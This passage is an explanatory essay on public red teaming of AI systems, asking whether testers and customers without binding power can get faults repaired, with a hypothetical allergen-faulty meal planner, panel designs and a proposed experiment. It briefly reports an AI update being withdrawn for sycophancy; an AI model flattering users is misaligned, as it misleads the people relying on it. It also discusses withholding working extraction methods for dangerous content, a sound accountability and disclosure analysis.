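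The power to block training would matter more than the outside testing, because it would take a decision away from the developer, which no state law described here does. But the plan is meant for the most advanced models, and a parent who reported the cashew fault would gain nothing from it.

### Is participation without power just decoration?

Arguments about participation without power long predate those about AI. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser to the US government on involving residents in urban renewal, sorted participation into eight levels. At the bottom, officials hold meetings mainly to win people over. In the middle, which Arnstein called tokenism, officials inform people, consult them or give them a few committee seats, but keep the final decision. At the top, citizens share the decision or make it themselves.

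Most public red teaming belongs in the middle of Arnstein's ladder. Even the participants in Singapore, who voted on which biases mattered most, couldn't require anyone to remove them. Few public exercises have led to any reported change in a system.

This record only partly supports the critics' claim that all such participation is decorative. Developers sometimes respond to people who have no formal power, as OpenAI seems to have done when it withdrew its sycophantic update. The claim is more convincing for faults that affect few people or attract little attention, since a company can ignore those with little consequence.

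Opponents of binding public input worry that it would slow repairs. Suppose a customer panel that met once a month had to approve every change to the supermarket chain's allergen filter. If a tester found the cashew fault the day after a meeting, the planner could keep suggesting cashews for four weeks.

That is a good objection to letting a panel delay repairs, but a panel could instead have the power to demand them. For example, it could order the chain to switch off ingredient substitutions until the engineers fixed the fault, which they would be free to do at any time. Any delay would then leave the chain without the feature rather than put a child at risk.

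Panels can also make mistakes. Members might suspend a useful feature because of invented complaints, or insist on fixing a popular concern while a worse one goes unfixed. The campaign to bring back GPT-4o showed that many users can sincerely want something that may be bad for some of them. A panel would need expert advice and a quick appeals process, which would cost money and take time.

The other worry is that public control would expose dangerous details. A panel of ordinary customers shouldn't receive a working method for getting nerve-agent instructions out of a chatbot. A small vetted body could examine such findings, while the public learned only that a severe fault existed and whether the system had passed a retest. The European code already divides information in a similar way, with a full report for the AI Office and a summary for everyone else.

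Most findings about the meal planner don't need such secrecy. Telling customers that it may suggest cashews to allergic children would protect those children and give an attacker almost no help. The developer also shouldn't decide alone which findings are too dangerous to reveal, because it has an interest in hiding embarrassing ones.

Many of these problems could be avoided with a weaker duty, which would require the developer to answer every confirmed report by a deadline, either by fixing the problem or by explaining why it won't. The 2024 DEF CON contest worked partly like this, since OLMo's developer had agreed to rule on each report. But the American banks that must respond to customers' complaints show that such a duty may achieve little by itself, so it would probably need a penalty for companies that keep giving bad reasons.

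### A record that could settle the dispute

Better records could show how much power people need to get faults repaired. For each finding, a company would record who reported it and when, how serious it was, what the company decided and why, when it repaired the fault, if it did, and whether the repair passed a retest. It would also record whether the fault came back and whether anyone misused published details of the fault.

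The totals alone could mislead. Suppose the supermarket chain receives 60 confirmed findings from hired testers and 60 from customers:

| | Hired testers: repaired | Customers: repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Serious faults | 36 of 40 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Minor faults | 8 of 20 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| All faults | 44 of 60 (73%) | 29 of 60 (48%) |

The chain treats equally serious faults alike, whoever reports them. It seems to neglect its customers because they report more minor faults. But if the chain's own staff decide which faults are serious, they could make neglect look fair by marking customers' reports as minor. People outside the chain should therefore rate each fault without knowing who found it.

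This comparison would show whether hired testers get better treatment, but not whether giving customers power would lead to more repairs. To test that, the chain could randomly assign half of 200 confirmed but non-urgent customer findings to a binding track. It would have to repair those within 30 days or switch off the feature, unless an independent reviewer excused it, and would treat the other half as advice. With 100 findings in each group, the experiment would have slightly more than an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the repair rate from 50 to 70 percent.

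If the chain repaired many more of the binding findings without introducing new faults, that would strongly support the critics of participation without power. If it repaired both groups equally often and equally fast, formal power would have added little, at least at that company. If the binding repairs were rushed and broke other things, or delayed urgent repairs, the opponents of binding input would have the better case. The chain might also move engineers from the non-binding findings to the binding ones, which would exaggerate the benefit of binding input. To check for this, it would need to compare the total number of repairs with the number in earlier months.

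An experiment with non-urgent faults couldn't test whether disclosing the details of dangerous ones helps attackers. To test that, a government institute could compare severe faults that developers had disclosed in different amounts of detail, and check how soon attackers exploited them and how soon developers repaired them. Developers would probably disclose the least about the most dangerous faults, so the institute would have to compare faults of similar severity.

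Current rules will produce only parts of such a record. Developers that follow the European code must tell the AI Office whether and how outside evaluators influenced a release, but that report is confidential. In 2027, California will start publishing anonymised totals of critical incidents, and the Illinois audits will begin a year later. None of these would include the supermarket chain's ordinary faults, so the chain would have to keep its own record and have someone independent check it.
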